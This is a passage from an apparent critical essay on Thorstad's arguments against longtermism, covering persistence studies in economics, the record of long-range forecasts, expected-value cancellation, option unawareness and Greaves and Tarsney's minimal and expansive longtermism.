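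But the results are less uniform than he suggests. Quang Tri still had high poverty rates, and Miguel and Roland speculate that the effects of extremely intense bombing might persist. *Apocalypse Laos* (2021) concludes that the legacy of American bombing has held back economic growth in Laos, which remains one of the world's poorest countries.

### The slave trade, the plough and the Church

Other studies, by contrast, claim to have found effects lasting for centuries, and Thorstad mentions three groups of them. Nunn (2008) and Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) argued that the slave trade lowered incomes and social trust in the African regions it hit hardest. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2011, 2013) traced differences in fertility norms and in the division of work between men and women to the introduction of the plough. Schulz and colleagues (2019) credited the Catholic Church with spreading the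 psychological traits that researchers call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

Thorstad gives three reasons to be careful with these findings. Other researchers dispute many of them, there are few such findings, and most of the events also had short-term effects of comparable importance. For example, the slave trade killed and enslaved millions of people, and the plough greatly increased harvests. The third reason counts against swamping, but Thorstad doesn't estimate the size of the short-term or long-term effects. If the slave trade did make large regions poorer and less trusting for several generations, the later harm could be larger than he allows.

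A better reason to doubt that these cases help the longtermist is that, even if the plough did change relations between men and women for thousands of years, the first farmers to use one could not have known that it would. Their choice would then be a good example of ex post longtermism but a poor example of ex ante longtermism.

### When neighbouring places count as separate evidence

The statistical dispute is about how these studies compare places. A typical study measures a historical feature of many places, such as exposure to the slave trade, and tests whether it predicts an outcome in the same places today. The usual tests can be badly misleading because places near each other tend to be alike. For example, many things differ between northern and southern Italy, so two of those things may be closely correlated across Italian towns without having anything to do with each other.

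Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how serious the problem can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. The two sets of values were unrelated, but within each set, neighbouring towns had similar values. A t-statistic above about 2 normally counts as significant and should turn up by chance about 5% of the time. With no correction for location, 38% of their simulations produced a t-statistic above 2, and 8% produced one above 4. In one simulation, neighbouring towns were so alike that all 250 together gave about as much information about an average as a dozen independent towns would.

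*The Standard Errors of Persistence*, published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025, re-ran a leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. Adding simple controls for geography made 11 of the results insignificant. With the paper's full method, which removes broad geographic trends and groups the places into a few large clusters, two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level and two more at 10%. Kelly, who co-wrote that paper, had earlier applied simpler checks to 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence* and found that the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

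This seriously weakens the evidence for lasting effects, but it isn't evidence that effects fade. An effect could be large and still be impossible to measure with data like these. Conley and Kelly conclude about the legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They also stress that they re-ran one regression per study and are not trying to disprove any particular finding.

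Thorstad goes further when he calls the field's findings "largely negative", citing a 2012 comment by Albouy, a 2019 paper by Colella and colleagues and a 2021 review by Voth. Albouy's comment concerns a single study, which linked the death rates of European colonists to the quality of modern institutions, and the paper by Colella and colleagues is about statistical method. Neither measures how often historical actions had lasting effects. The Vietnamese study supports him better because its confidence interval excludes a large average effect on poverty.

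Even that interval may be too narrow. Miguel and Roland calculated their standard errors by grouping districts into about 55 provinces. In Conley and Kelly's simulations, standard errors based on 36 clusters were still too small when neighbouring places were very alike. If the same is true of Vietnam, the effect on poverty could be somewhat larger than the interval allows.

### What a comparison between districts leaves out

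Even if the bombing studies are entirely correct, they can't measure effects on a country as a whole, because they compare bombed places with other places in the same country. In 2005, income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. Miguel and Roland say that Vietnam might be much richer today if there had been no war, but they call this speculative because the countries differ in so many other ways.

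Comparing bombed and unbombed districts can also understate the damage, because the gap between them may shrink partly as the loss spreads to both. If workers and capital move freely, incomes will even out across districts whether or not the country recovers. Incomes will also even out if the government taxes the unbombed districts to rebuild the others, and there is evidence that the Vietnamese state invested extra money in heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s.

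Recovery can also mean either regaining the old population or catching up with the old trend. Thorstad gives the example of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. But a city that would have kept growing can regain its old population and still be ten years behind. At 2% growth a year, a ten-year delay leaves it 18% smaller than it would have been, for as long as the growth continues. Davis and Weinstein answer this objection better than Thorstad's example does, because they compared cities with their pre-war trends and found that the typical city had caught up. However, they measured each city's share of the national population, so they could not have detected a ten-year delay across all of Japan.

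Economists need to compare affected places with similar unaffected ones, but the most successful inventions, religions and laws often leave no place unaffected. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that the field's methods may prevent it from examining every kind of persistent effect. Journals may create the opposite bias by preferring surprising claims about the distant past to reports that nothing lasted. The published studies are therefore a poor guide to how often actions have lasting effects, and could understate or overstate it.

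Even if economists had picked 30 historical actions at random and shown that none had a large lasting effect, they could only conclude, at the usual 95% level, that no more than about one action in ten has such an effect. Much rarer effects can still matter, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth a thousand lives in expectation. Studies of typical actions therefore provide little evidence about the rare ones that, as the power-law table shows, may supply most of the expected value.

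To assume a fat tail, a longtermist still needs a reason to think that a particular option could have an enormous lasting effect. The bombing studies suggest that such effects are less likely for many ordinary options. In the growth model that fits the Vietnamese results, an economy that loses capital returns to a level set by factors such as its technology and institutions, and an economy that receives extra capital should return to the same level. Someone who pays for a factory or a road, and changes nothing else, should therefore expect most of the economic benefit to fade. Some models represent this as decay at a fixed rate.

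### Why extinction is different

Japanese cities recovered because there were people left to rebuild them. In studies of this kind, economists compare the descendants of survivors, so no such study can include an extinction. Evidence that survivors recover is a reason to think many disasters will not end humanity, but it can't show that extinction would be temporary.

Thorstad makes a separate argument about threats other than asteroids. If the overall risk is high, he objects, another catastrophe may soon follow the one we prevent. This objection depends on how long the risk stays high, which might not be long. If the risk is low, he adds, the coming catastrophe will be hard to identify and prevent. That isn't always true, since the risk from the largest asteroids was tiny and astronomers still found nearly all of them. It depends on whether people can observe the threat as easily as they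 can observe large asteroids.

The evidence from history is therefore most useful for judging options that would leave humanity alive and its basic institutions unchanged. It is much less useful for judging efforts to prevent extinction, or technology that could keep institutions in place far longer than any past ruler did. Thorstad does not rest his case on this evidence. He says there is "no doubt" that some actions have a nontrivial probability of changing the future's value by far more than their short-term effects, and he concludes that rapid diminution is not enough without washing out. An action that could change the next thousand years may still have little expected value if nobody can tell whether the change would be for the better.

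## The sack of Carthage and the record of long-range forecasts

In 146 BC a Roman army destroyed Carthage, Rome's old rival across the Mediterranean, and enslaved the survivors. Thorstad treats this as an action whose effects clearly lasted. It cemented Rome's empire and changed the course of Western civilisation, so people live differently today. But he says it is still very difficult to tell whether they live better or worse, and the Romans had far less evidence than we do.

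*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) distinguishes two ways people might fail to improve the far future. They may lack the power to make a lasting difference, or they may have it but be unable to tell which actions would help and which would harm. The studies of bombed cities concern the first problem, while Carthage illustrates the second, because Rome had all the power it needed but lacked knowledge.

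This kind of ignorance makes the possible good and bad effects cancel out. Thorstad gives the example of driving down the road. You might crash into the woman who would otherwise have founded a world government, or into her chief opponent. Either crash could matter for centuries, but you have no reason to think one is more likely than the other, so they cancel out in the expected value of the drive. If the same is true of Carthage, the far future gave the Roman Senate no reason to attack or to hold back, and the killing and enslaving of the city's people should have decided the matter.

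### How a weak forecast shrinks

Thorstad gives two arguments that washing out is common. First, evidence about long-term effects is scarce. Many Bayesians, who treat beliefs as probabilities, think that someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value should start with a probability distribution that is symmetric around zero. Weak evidence then moves her only slightly away from it. Second, some things are hard to forecast even with plenty of evidence, so a forecast of a large benefit may reflect little more than the data and model the forecaster happened to use.

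He borrows a formula for this from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Let $U$ be the true long-term value of an action, with a normal prior that has mean zero and variance $\sigma_U^2$. A forecast $s$ equals $U$ plus a random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$E[U\mid s]=D\,s,\qquad D=\frac{1}{1+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_U^2}.$$

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 10 lives and a forecaster predicts a benefit of 20. If the forecast's error also has a standard deviation of 10, $D$ is one half and you should expect a benefit of 10 lives. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, $D$ is 1/101 and you should expect about 0.2. You then learn almost nothing from the forecast, and your standard deviation falls only from 10 lives to 9.95.

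This correction matters a great deal to someone who picks the most promising of many options. If she compares a hundred options, and each forecast has an error of 100 lives, the highest forecast will average about 250 lives. Nearly all of that is luck, and she should expect a real benefit of about 2.5 lives.

But the formula can't show that long-term effects are negligible, because the answer depends on the prior's standard deviation, which is 10 lives here. If you multiply every number in the example by 100,000, $D$ is still 1/101, but a forecast benefit of two million lives now shrinks to about 20,000. Someone who thinks an action might affect 10¹⁴ lives would start with a standard deviation larger than 10.

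The correlation between forecasts and true values is $\sqrt{D}$, and a forecast typically shifts the expected value by about $\sigma_U\sqrt{D}$, where $\sigma_U$ is the prior standard deviation. If $\sigma_U$ is a million lives, even a correlation of 0.001 leaves a typical shift of a thousand lives, up or down. Long-term effects therefore wash out only if foresight declines faster than the stakes grow. *When decay meets stakes*, a short response to a recent book on longtermism, makes this comparison with a toy model. It suggests that longtermist priorities can survive declining foresight if the stakes keep growing, if research slows the decline, and if people choose interventions that would still work if their models were wrong. How fast foresight declines is an empirical question.

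### Forecasts that researchers have graded

The best-known evidence comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts about matters such as elections, economic growth and defence spending. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the scores of Tetlock's forecasts for one or two years ahead with the scores of his longer-range ones, mostly for three to five years ahead.

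The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average at short horizons and about 16 at longer ones. The share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to 13%. Tarsney points out that the experts stayed significantly above chance, though people sometimes cite Tetlock's later remark that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out" as if they had reached it. Still, experts did little better than people from other fields, and they had trouble beating simple extrapolation.

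Tetlock had also asked some questions about the next 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, backed by a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives forecasters a fair chance.

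Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In the table, "base rate" is the score for giving every country the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known beforehand. "No change" is the score for always answering 0%.

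| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | No change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Their error was about half that of the base rate. On questions about borders, expertise made no difference, and forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at ten years but only about an eighth smaller at 25.

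This is a small study. The 25-year nuclear result depends on five positive outcomes among 42 questions, and all five concern India, Pakistan or North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period.

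They also extend the trends to see how accuracy might decline later. On that projection, the nuclear experts would still beat 50–50 guessing after a hundred years, while people forecasting borders would do no better than guessing soon after fifty. But 50–50 guessing is a weak benchmark when the event is rare. Answering "no" to every 25-year nuclear question takes no foresight, yet it scores 0.12, less than half the 0.25 for 50–50 guessing (lower is better).

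### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Researchers have graded many more forecasts of technology, but the results are less informative. Fye and colleagues (2013), quoted by Tarsney, concluded that "long-term forecasts have a worse success rate than a random guess". Muehlhauser isn't convinced by their model of a random guess, but he thought their method unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up on forecasts at least ten years ahead.

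That follow-up, by Mullins (2018), aimed to grade at least 400 forecasts, most of them from the 1960s onwards. Mullins treated each as a claim about when something would first happen, which produced some odd verdicts. A 1978 forecast said 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was fairly close, at 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Another said fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and there is no date on which that "first happens". Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study. He finds many of the same weaknesses in other reviews, including one by Kott and Perconti (2018) of forecasts of military technology over 20 to 30 years.

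The record of long-range forecasting is hard to judge partly because of how the old forecasts were made. In 1964 someone predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can mark that right or wrong without a standard of reliability. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident mistake from a long shot that failed. The forecasts usually have no baseline for comparison, so a high success rate may only mean that the questions were easy. Because few of the original projects planned to check the answers, their forecasters also had little reason to try hard.

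These faults weaken the record as evidence for either side. Thorstad calls the record "mixed", which is fair, and suspects that accuracy falls rapidly over longer periods. The border forecasts fit that suspicion, but so far the nuclear forecasts don't.

### Centuries, and value as a whole

None of these studies comes close to the far future. Tarsney knows of no data set for measuring the accuracy of forecasts more than a century ahead. David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the problem in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", a chapter in the 2025 volume that Greaves and colleagues edited. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an essay responding to the chapter, Bernard and Vivalt argue that nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data make it very hard to forecast events decades or centuries ahead.

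Newer research has produced forecasts on the subjects longtermists care about, but it is too early to check the long-range ones. Tetlock (2025) lists among his publications the initial results of a tournament on existential risk, which appeared that year in the International Journal of Forecasting. A tournament like this can show what people believe and whether they can persuade one another, but not who is right about a catastrophe decades away, and nobody would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction.

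Nuclear war raises a milder version of this problem. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation experts gave 11% on average and the other forecasters 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Had one happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73 on the combined 10- and 25-year questions. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the experts judged the risk well. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no attack in those 25 years. For the century to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answer, 40% and 42%, so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing between them.

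Thorstad reports that most economists and risk analysts avoid such questions because they lack data and theories and think the systems are inherently unpredictable. Many who advise on very long-term risks now plan for a range of possibilities without giving probabilities. He counts this as some evidence that the far future is too unpredictable to forecast.

In a comment in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, the economist Shakked Noy argues that mainstream economics has produced little useful longtermist research and is unlikely to produce much soon. Noy is talking about the work that top journals publish and the profession rewards, so career incentives may also partly explain the economists' silence on long-range forecasts. In any case, an expert who declines to give probabilities hasn't said that benefit and harm are equally likely, which is what washing out requires.

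The studies also test forecasts of single quantities or events, while longtermists need to predict overall value. Thorstad observes that it is fairly easy to predict how many malaria deaths a bednet programme will directly prevent. But the programme may also affect population size, economic growth and government services, and a good forecast of deaths prevented is little help in predicting the sum of these effects.

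Finally, most of the graded forecasts concern what will happen, while a decision depends on what difference an action makes. This distinction can help the longtermist. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values improve or worsen by one step in each period, with equal probability. Nobody can predict how good those values will be in a thousand years. But a reform that raises them from 2 to 3 today also raises their expected level by one step at every later date, because the random changes are the same with or without the reform.

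The reform's effect would wash out if later events could turn it from good to bad. This can happen in chaotic systems such as the weather, where a tiny change now can cause a large, unpredictable change later. Tarsney takes seriously the possibility that societies behave this way. The sack of Carthage affected who ruled, traded and was born across a whole region, and its later consequences look much more like changes in the weather than like one step on a scale.

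### How exact the cancellation must be

Suppose an action has probability $p$ of a good effect of size $V$ and probability $q$ of an equally large bad one. Its expected effect is

$$pV-qV=(p-q)V.$$

Let $p$ be one in a million and $V$ be 10¹⁴ lives, the cautious estimate of humanity's future. If the action carried no risk of harm, it would save 100 million lives in expectation. The table shows how this number shrinks as the bad effect becomes almost as likely as the good one.

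| $q$ as a share of $p$ | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million |
| 90% | 10 million |
| 99% | 1 million |
| 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 99.99995% | 50 |

If the best alternative saves 50 lives in the short term, the probabilities of good and bad outcomes have to match to within one part in two million before the alternative is as good. Thorstad says his argument doesn't need perfect symmetry, because an imperfectly symmetric distribution can also produce significant cancellation. It can, but at these stakes even 99% cancellation would not change the choice.

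Washing out is stronger when combined with rapid diminution. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the action saves 100 lives in expectation before cancellation. If 90% of that cancels, 10 lives are left and the alternative is clearly better. Thorstad intends his factors to work together, and this example depends on both.

A symmetric prior justifies near-perfect cancellation when there is no relevant evidence at all, as with the drive down the road. For every story in which the crash improves history, you can tell an equally likely one in which it makes history worse. But people who propose an action for its long-term benefits usually give a reason, and even a weak reason makes $p$ larger than $q$ unless there is an equally good reason on the other side. The shrinkage formula reduces a forecast of 100 million lives to 50 only if the standard deviation of the forecast's error is about 1,400 times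 the prior's, and poor evidence alone doesn't imply a ratio that large.

A steady decline in foresight might produce near-perfect cancellation. Suppose an effect begins with a clear direction, so that $p-q$ is nearly as large as $p$. If this advantage halves every 25 years, it will fall below one two-millionth of its original size in about 525 years. Near-perfect cancellation is therefore a real possibility for any benefit that depends on people and governments responding as expected for many centuries. Nobody has measured such a rate, and forecasts over 5 to 25 years can't show whether foresight keeps halving or levels off.

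A large $V$ doesn't help someone who has no idea whether $p$ is greater than $q$. If $p-q$ is equally likely to be positive or negative by any given amount, its expected value is zero, and so is the action's. The longtermist needs some reason to expect more good than harm, and even modern historians don't seem to have one for the sack of Carthage. When there are weighty reasons on both sides, as in what philosophers call complex cluelessness, Thorstad grants that a symmetric distribution may be the wrong model.

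### Whether survival is easier to foresee

The cancellation arithmetic supports Thorstad's exception for extinction, where the only question of value is whether humanity's survival would be good. If the future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad, survival has a fifth of the expected value it would have if a good future were certain. Moderate optimism is therefore enough to make survival valuable in expectation, provided the bad futures wouldn't be bad to a much greater degree than the good ones would be good.

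Predicting how long humanity will survive is much harder. If the risk of extinction is $f$ every year, the chance of surviving $T$ years is $(1-f)^T$. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. With a yearly risk of 0.01%, the chances are 99% and 37%. A century without extinction would be only weak evidence for the lower rate, yet the expected number of future lives depends heavily on which rate is right.

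People can decide whether to fund a project to prevent extinction without fully answering this question. They are trying to steer the world into one persistent state instead of another. On Tarsney's account, the value of doing so depends on how much better that state is, how much the project raises its probability, and how long each state would last.

With extinction, the worse state certainly continues. According to an abstract in the Bank of Canada's *C5* (2007), a list of work on econometric modelling, when an economic variable keeps a stable average, forecasts beyond a certain horizon add nothing to knowing that average. An extinct species has no such average to return to. A donor can therefore know that extinction this century would still matter in the year 3000 without predicting that year's politics. But she needs to know whether her project will make extinction this century more or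 less likely. That requires a forecast over decades, and the record provides some evidence about forecasts of that length.

The record is only moderately encouraging. Specialists did foresee which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, so forecasts of a technological danger over 25 years can be informative. But they were forecasting the danger itself. A donor also has to predict how governments, companies and rivals will respond to her project, which could increase the risk if they respond badly. Astronomers can largely ignore such responses when they calculate an orbit, but in other fields the responses may determine whether $p$ is greater than $q$.

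A new law or a change in moral values is harder to judge, because forecasters must predict both how long it will last and whether it will do good. Most decisions don't involve extinction or any other state that would obviously last. The long-term value of a hospital or a bus route depends on its effects on growth, population and politics over many generations, and no record of forecasts scored against outcomes shows that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good or bad.

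## Preventing childhood blindness and other ordinary choices

In his dissertation, Beckstead suggested that preventing a child from going blind may do most of its good in the far future. Thorstad reports two ways this could happen. Children who can see may speed up their country's economic development, and they may change the world's course by playing a different part in the national or world economy.

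Thorstad argues that preventing one child's blindness seldom makes a lasting difference to the far future, and that any difference it does make might be for the worse. The main reason to prevent the blindness is therefore that the child will be able to see.

A draft of the paper has a longer answer, which the accepted version leaves out. Thorstad argues there that even an atomic bomb didn't permanently damage the economy of a medium-sized city, so one more healthy worker is unlikely to have a lasting effect on a nation's. Some of the children may run large companies, but he doubts that their regions would have developed very differently without them. They might also found or oppose a world government, but nobody can be sure which would be better, since a world government founded too early could become a tyranny or delay better institutions by centuries. He adds that blindness may not stop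 anyone from doing these things.

### Putting numbers on one child

A donor can't tell in advance which children will change history, so she has to consider the average effect, and a few exceptional children could account for most of that average. A claim about "most particular children" therefore doesn't settle the matter. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that preventing blindness is worth a fifth of a 60-year life to the child, or 12 years.

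Economic development is the easier of Beckstead's two routes to estimate. Greaves and Tarsney doubt that faster growth does enormous long-term good, because beyond a certain point more income seems to add little to welfare, and the Earth can support only a limited number of people. If welfare eventually levels off, faster growth only gets us to that level sooner.

Suppose ten billion people contribute equally to the world's progress, and life at the final level is twice as good as now. One person who works for 40 years helps the world reach that level 40 ten-billionths of a year sooner, or about an eighth of a second. Ten billion people each gain that eighth of a second, which adds up to 40 years of life at today's quality. Preventing one child's blindness is likely to gain less than this, because a child in a poor country will probably contribute less than an equal share, and many blind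 people work too. The gain could be more or less than 12 years, but it is far less than millions of years.

Space settlement could make the gain much larger. Greaves and Tarsney note that the number of galaxies humanity could reach falls every year, so starting to settle space earlier might permanently raise the level at which welfare levels off. They call this perhaps the best longtermist argument for growth.

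The other way Beckstead suggests that preventing a child's blindness could matter in the long term is by changing the world's course, which could include its chance of survival. With 10¹⁴ future lives, preventing the child's blindness does more good in the long term than in the short term if it raises humanity's chance of survival by more than 0.2 divided by 10¹⁴, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. If everyone now alive together makes a difference of one percentage point to that chance, the average person's share is about 10⁻¹², hundreds of times the threshold. So the fact that one person has little influence doesn't show that the short-term good is greater.

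But people also create risks. Suppose sight increases a person's contribution by a tenth, and 99% of that increase cancels out because it is almost as likely to do harm as good. About 10⁻¹⁵ remains, just below the threshold. With 10²⁴ future lives, canceling 99% would be far from enough, and Thorstad's argument would hold only if we had almost no idea whether the effect was good or bad. That seems true for a child the donor knows nothing about.

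### Options nobody has thought of

Even if every ordinary way of spending the money has little long-term value, an unusual one might have a great deal, and a single swamping option can be enough to bring the decision within longtermism's scope. Thorstad's argument therefore relies on option unawareness.

Thorstad asks you to imagine masked attackers chasing you down an alley. You can turn right, turn left, or stop and fight. You are also passing a weak ventilation pipe that would spray them with hot steam if you broke it. You can see the pipe and know enough physics to work this out, but it hasn't occurred to you. Many decision theorists think you do nothing wrong by running. When they judge a choice ex ante, they already allow for what you don't know about the value of your options, so they think they should also allow for options you haven't noticed. (Consequences you haven't thought of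 are a separate problem.) On this view, breaking the pipe is an option only for someone who thinks of it.

Suppose you have $5,000 to spend on preventing childhood blindness. There may be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would significantly improve the world's long-term course. Perhaps someone could identify these children and days from information we already have, though the calculation would be astronomically complex. Swamping longtermism may be true of your decision if every physically possible use of your money counts as an option, but it is much less likely to be true if you are choosing among the half-dozen best-known organisations.

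In the alley example, once you think of the pipe, you can see that breaking it is a good idea. But if you happened to think of the right seventeen children, you still wouldn't know they were the right ones without the calculation. The children example is therefore mainly about how little we can foresee, and unawareness adds little to it.

Thorstad also applies the restriction to only part of his definition. When he compares an option's long-term good with the short-term effects of the alternatives, he counts every alternative, including those the agent hasn't thought of, so that an option won't stop being a swamping option when she learns of others. But another undiscovered group of seventeen children might do enormous good within fifty years, for instance if one of them develops a vaccine. The long-term good of any option a donor knows about would then have to exceed that short-term good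 too. This makes swamping longtermism harder to establish for a reason unrelated to the far future.

### A dozen options or a billion

Thorstad next argues from the number of options. If the vast majority aren't swamping options, a choice among a dozen probably doesn't contain one, but a choice among billions probably does. He gives no figures for how rare they are. Let $p$ be the share of options that are swamping options, and suppose that each option's chance is independent of the others. The probability that a choice among $n$ options contains at least one is

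$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Options in the choice | $p$ = 1 in a million | $p$ = 1 in 100 | $p$ = 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0012% | 11% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.996% | almost certain |
| 1 million | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 billion | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |

The argument works very well if one option in a million is a swamping option and badly if one in ten is, although "most options aren't swamping options" is true in both cases. In his early talk, Thorstad acknowledged that the argument depends on how strong "most" is. The historical evidence can't establish the stronger version, because a rate of one in ten would still be possible even if thirty random actions had no large lasting effect.

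The options in a real choice are rarely independent. Half a dozen charities that prevent blindness in similar ways are likely to have similar long-term effects, so if one is a swamping option, the others probably are too. If either all the options were swamping or none were, the chance of finding a swamping option would be one in a million whether the donor considered twelve options or a billion, so her limited awareness would make no difference.

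Counting options is also harder than it sounds. You can divide $5,000 between two charities in 500,001 ways, to the nearest cent. A million children at risk can form about 3 × 10⁸⁷ groups of seventeen. Thorstad says that dividing one option into millions of nearly identical ones is unlikely to help the longtermist. He asks readers to count only relevantly different options, and admits that he has no formal test for relevant difference. If options are relevantly different only when their long-term prospects differ, you have to estimate those prospects before you can count the options, which makes the count unnecessary.

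The options people consider also aren't a random sample, because longtermists have searched for ones with large long-term benefits. A donor who is free to support any cause can fund one of the options they found, such as asteroid monitoring. Thorstad conceded in the talk that unawareness is not an objection to longtermism in this case. Longtermists already know of swamping options, or think they do, and if they knew of none they could fund research until they found one.

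### Choosing within one cause

The point about unawareness therefore matters mainly for donors who will support only one cause. Thorstad discussed such donors directly in the first version of the paper, where he argued that swamping longtermism often fails when we consider only a specific cause, such as the fight against malaria. He called this the area challenge.

In the talk, Thorstad explains the challenge by comparing asteroid detection with treating people for parasitic worms. Nearly all the long-term value of asteroid detection comes through a single path, a lower chance of extinction. To show that it is a swamping option, you need only show a small chance of great benefit along that path and a much smaller chance of equal harm. He illustrates this with a 1 in 100 million chance of a benefit worth 8 billion lives, which equals 80 lives in expectation.

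Deworming could affect the far future in many ways. The people you treat might live in a future centre of technology and bring spaceflight forward. But you might also treat the wrong region, or save someone who will make the future worse. Thorstad doesn't see how a longtermist could defend the chance of great benefit without admitting a similar chance of great harm. He also observes that even though GiveWell, a charity evaluator, is sympathetic to longtermism, it publishes hundreds of pages on the effects of such programmes without trying to forecast them over centuries. He doesn't treat this omission as decisive.

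Greaves and MacAskill's proposal to fund research into new options may not help here. Thorstad says its value depends on how likely researchers are to find good options and how good those would be. Searching within one cause can cost too much. To find the best place for deworming, researchers might have to examine millions of regions, and $5,000 spread over a million regions is half a cent each. Preventing extinction could justify spending trillions of dollars, but Thorstad estimates that billions would end the whole problem here, and a large search could cost a substantial part of that. He therefore thinks it would be better to treat people without searching.

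This comparison is fair only if research can do no more good than ending the disease would. A longtermist hopes that finding the right region would do vastly more good, in which case even a very expensive search could be worth it. The stronger objection is that researchers who examined the right region probably wouldn't recognise it.

Who imposes the restriction also matters. A trustee may be legally barred from spending a charity's money on anything except blindness, but a private donor who says "I want to help blind children" can change her mind. Swamping longtermism could be true of her choice about how to use $5,000 and false of her later choice among blindness charities. How much ordinary giving falls within its scope therefore depends partly on which of these choices we count as the donor's decision.

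The breadth of the cause also matters. Greaves and Tarsney cite a 2017 study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie of what it would take to bring every country's human and animal health systems up to international minimum standards. They find it convincing that, on most of the study's estimates of extinction risk, this would save more lives per dollar than bednets, even counting only the lower risk of extinction from pandemics. This option is open to a donor committed to global health but not to one committed to preventing blindness.

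Both donors could also invest their money and leave it to people in the distant future. Greaves and Tarsney think this may do much more good in the far future than anyone can do in the near future, even if the money is later spent on ordinary needs. They draw on Philip Trammell's argument that most philanthropists are impatient and so save too little. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, $5,000 becomes about $1.8 million in 200 years. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the fund survives and someone spends it well, and preventing a case of blindness costs ten times as much by then, waiting prevents nearly four times as many cases on average.

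This argument doesn't require a huge future population or any effect on extinction, so it seriously challenges Thorstad's assumption that a choice within one cause rarely contains a swamping option. But it assumes that children will still go blind from preventable causes in 200 years. If medicine has ended the problem by then, the money won't prevent any blindness. A fund for whatever people need most at that time is more likely to be useful.

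### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney's minimal longtermism is only the view that significantly more work should be done on existential risks from technology. Expansive longtermism goes further on three questions.

| Question | Consistent with minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
|---|---|---|
| What can greatly improve the far future? | Possibly only work aimed quite directly at technological risks | A very wide variety of actions |
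| In which decisions does the far future matter most? | Possibly only those of philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions of nearly everyone |
| How much can the world spend before this changes? | Possibly less than 2% of its income | Probably more than 50%, for at least several decades |

You can accept the expansive answer to one question and reject it for another. For example, you might think that education and good government greatly improve the far future, but that breakfast doesn't.

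On the first question, Greaves and Tarsney find a fairly robust case mostly for work on technological risks, including indirect work such as training forecasters or making war between great powers less likely. Outside that category, they think the most plausible candidates are saving for future philanthropists and promoting space settlement. They worry that using the word "longtermist" groups such valuable work with hopeless projects. If only technological risks matter, it would be more informative to say so than to talk about the far future.

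The answer to the third question depends on how quickly returns fall. In Greaves and Tarsney's spending model, the best share of world income to spend on reducing existential risk is 0.25% or 71%, depending on how much more good an extra dollar does there today than when given to people who live on $500 a year. The model assumes that an extra dollar spent on existential risk does half as much good each time spending doubles. A tenfold advantage therefore disappears once spending rises from today's 0.001% of world income to 0.01%. Giving everyone $500 would take 4% of world income, so the best ratio of consumption to risk reduction is 4 to 0.01, or 400 to 1, which gives the 0.25% result. A 10,000-fold advantage disappears only when spending reaches 10%, so the best ratio is 4 to 10, which gives the 71% result. Everyone would then have about $3,600 a year to live on.

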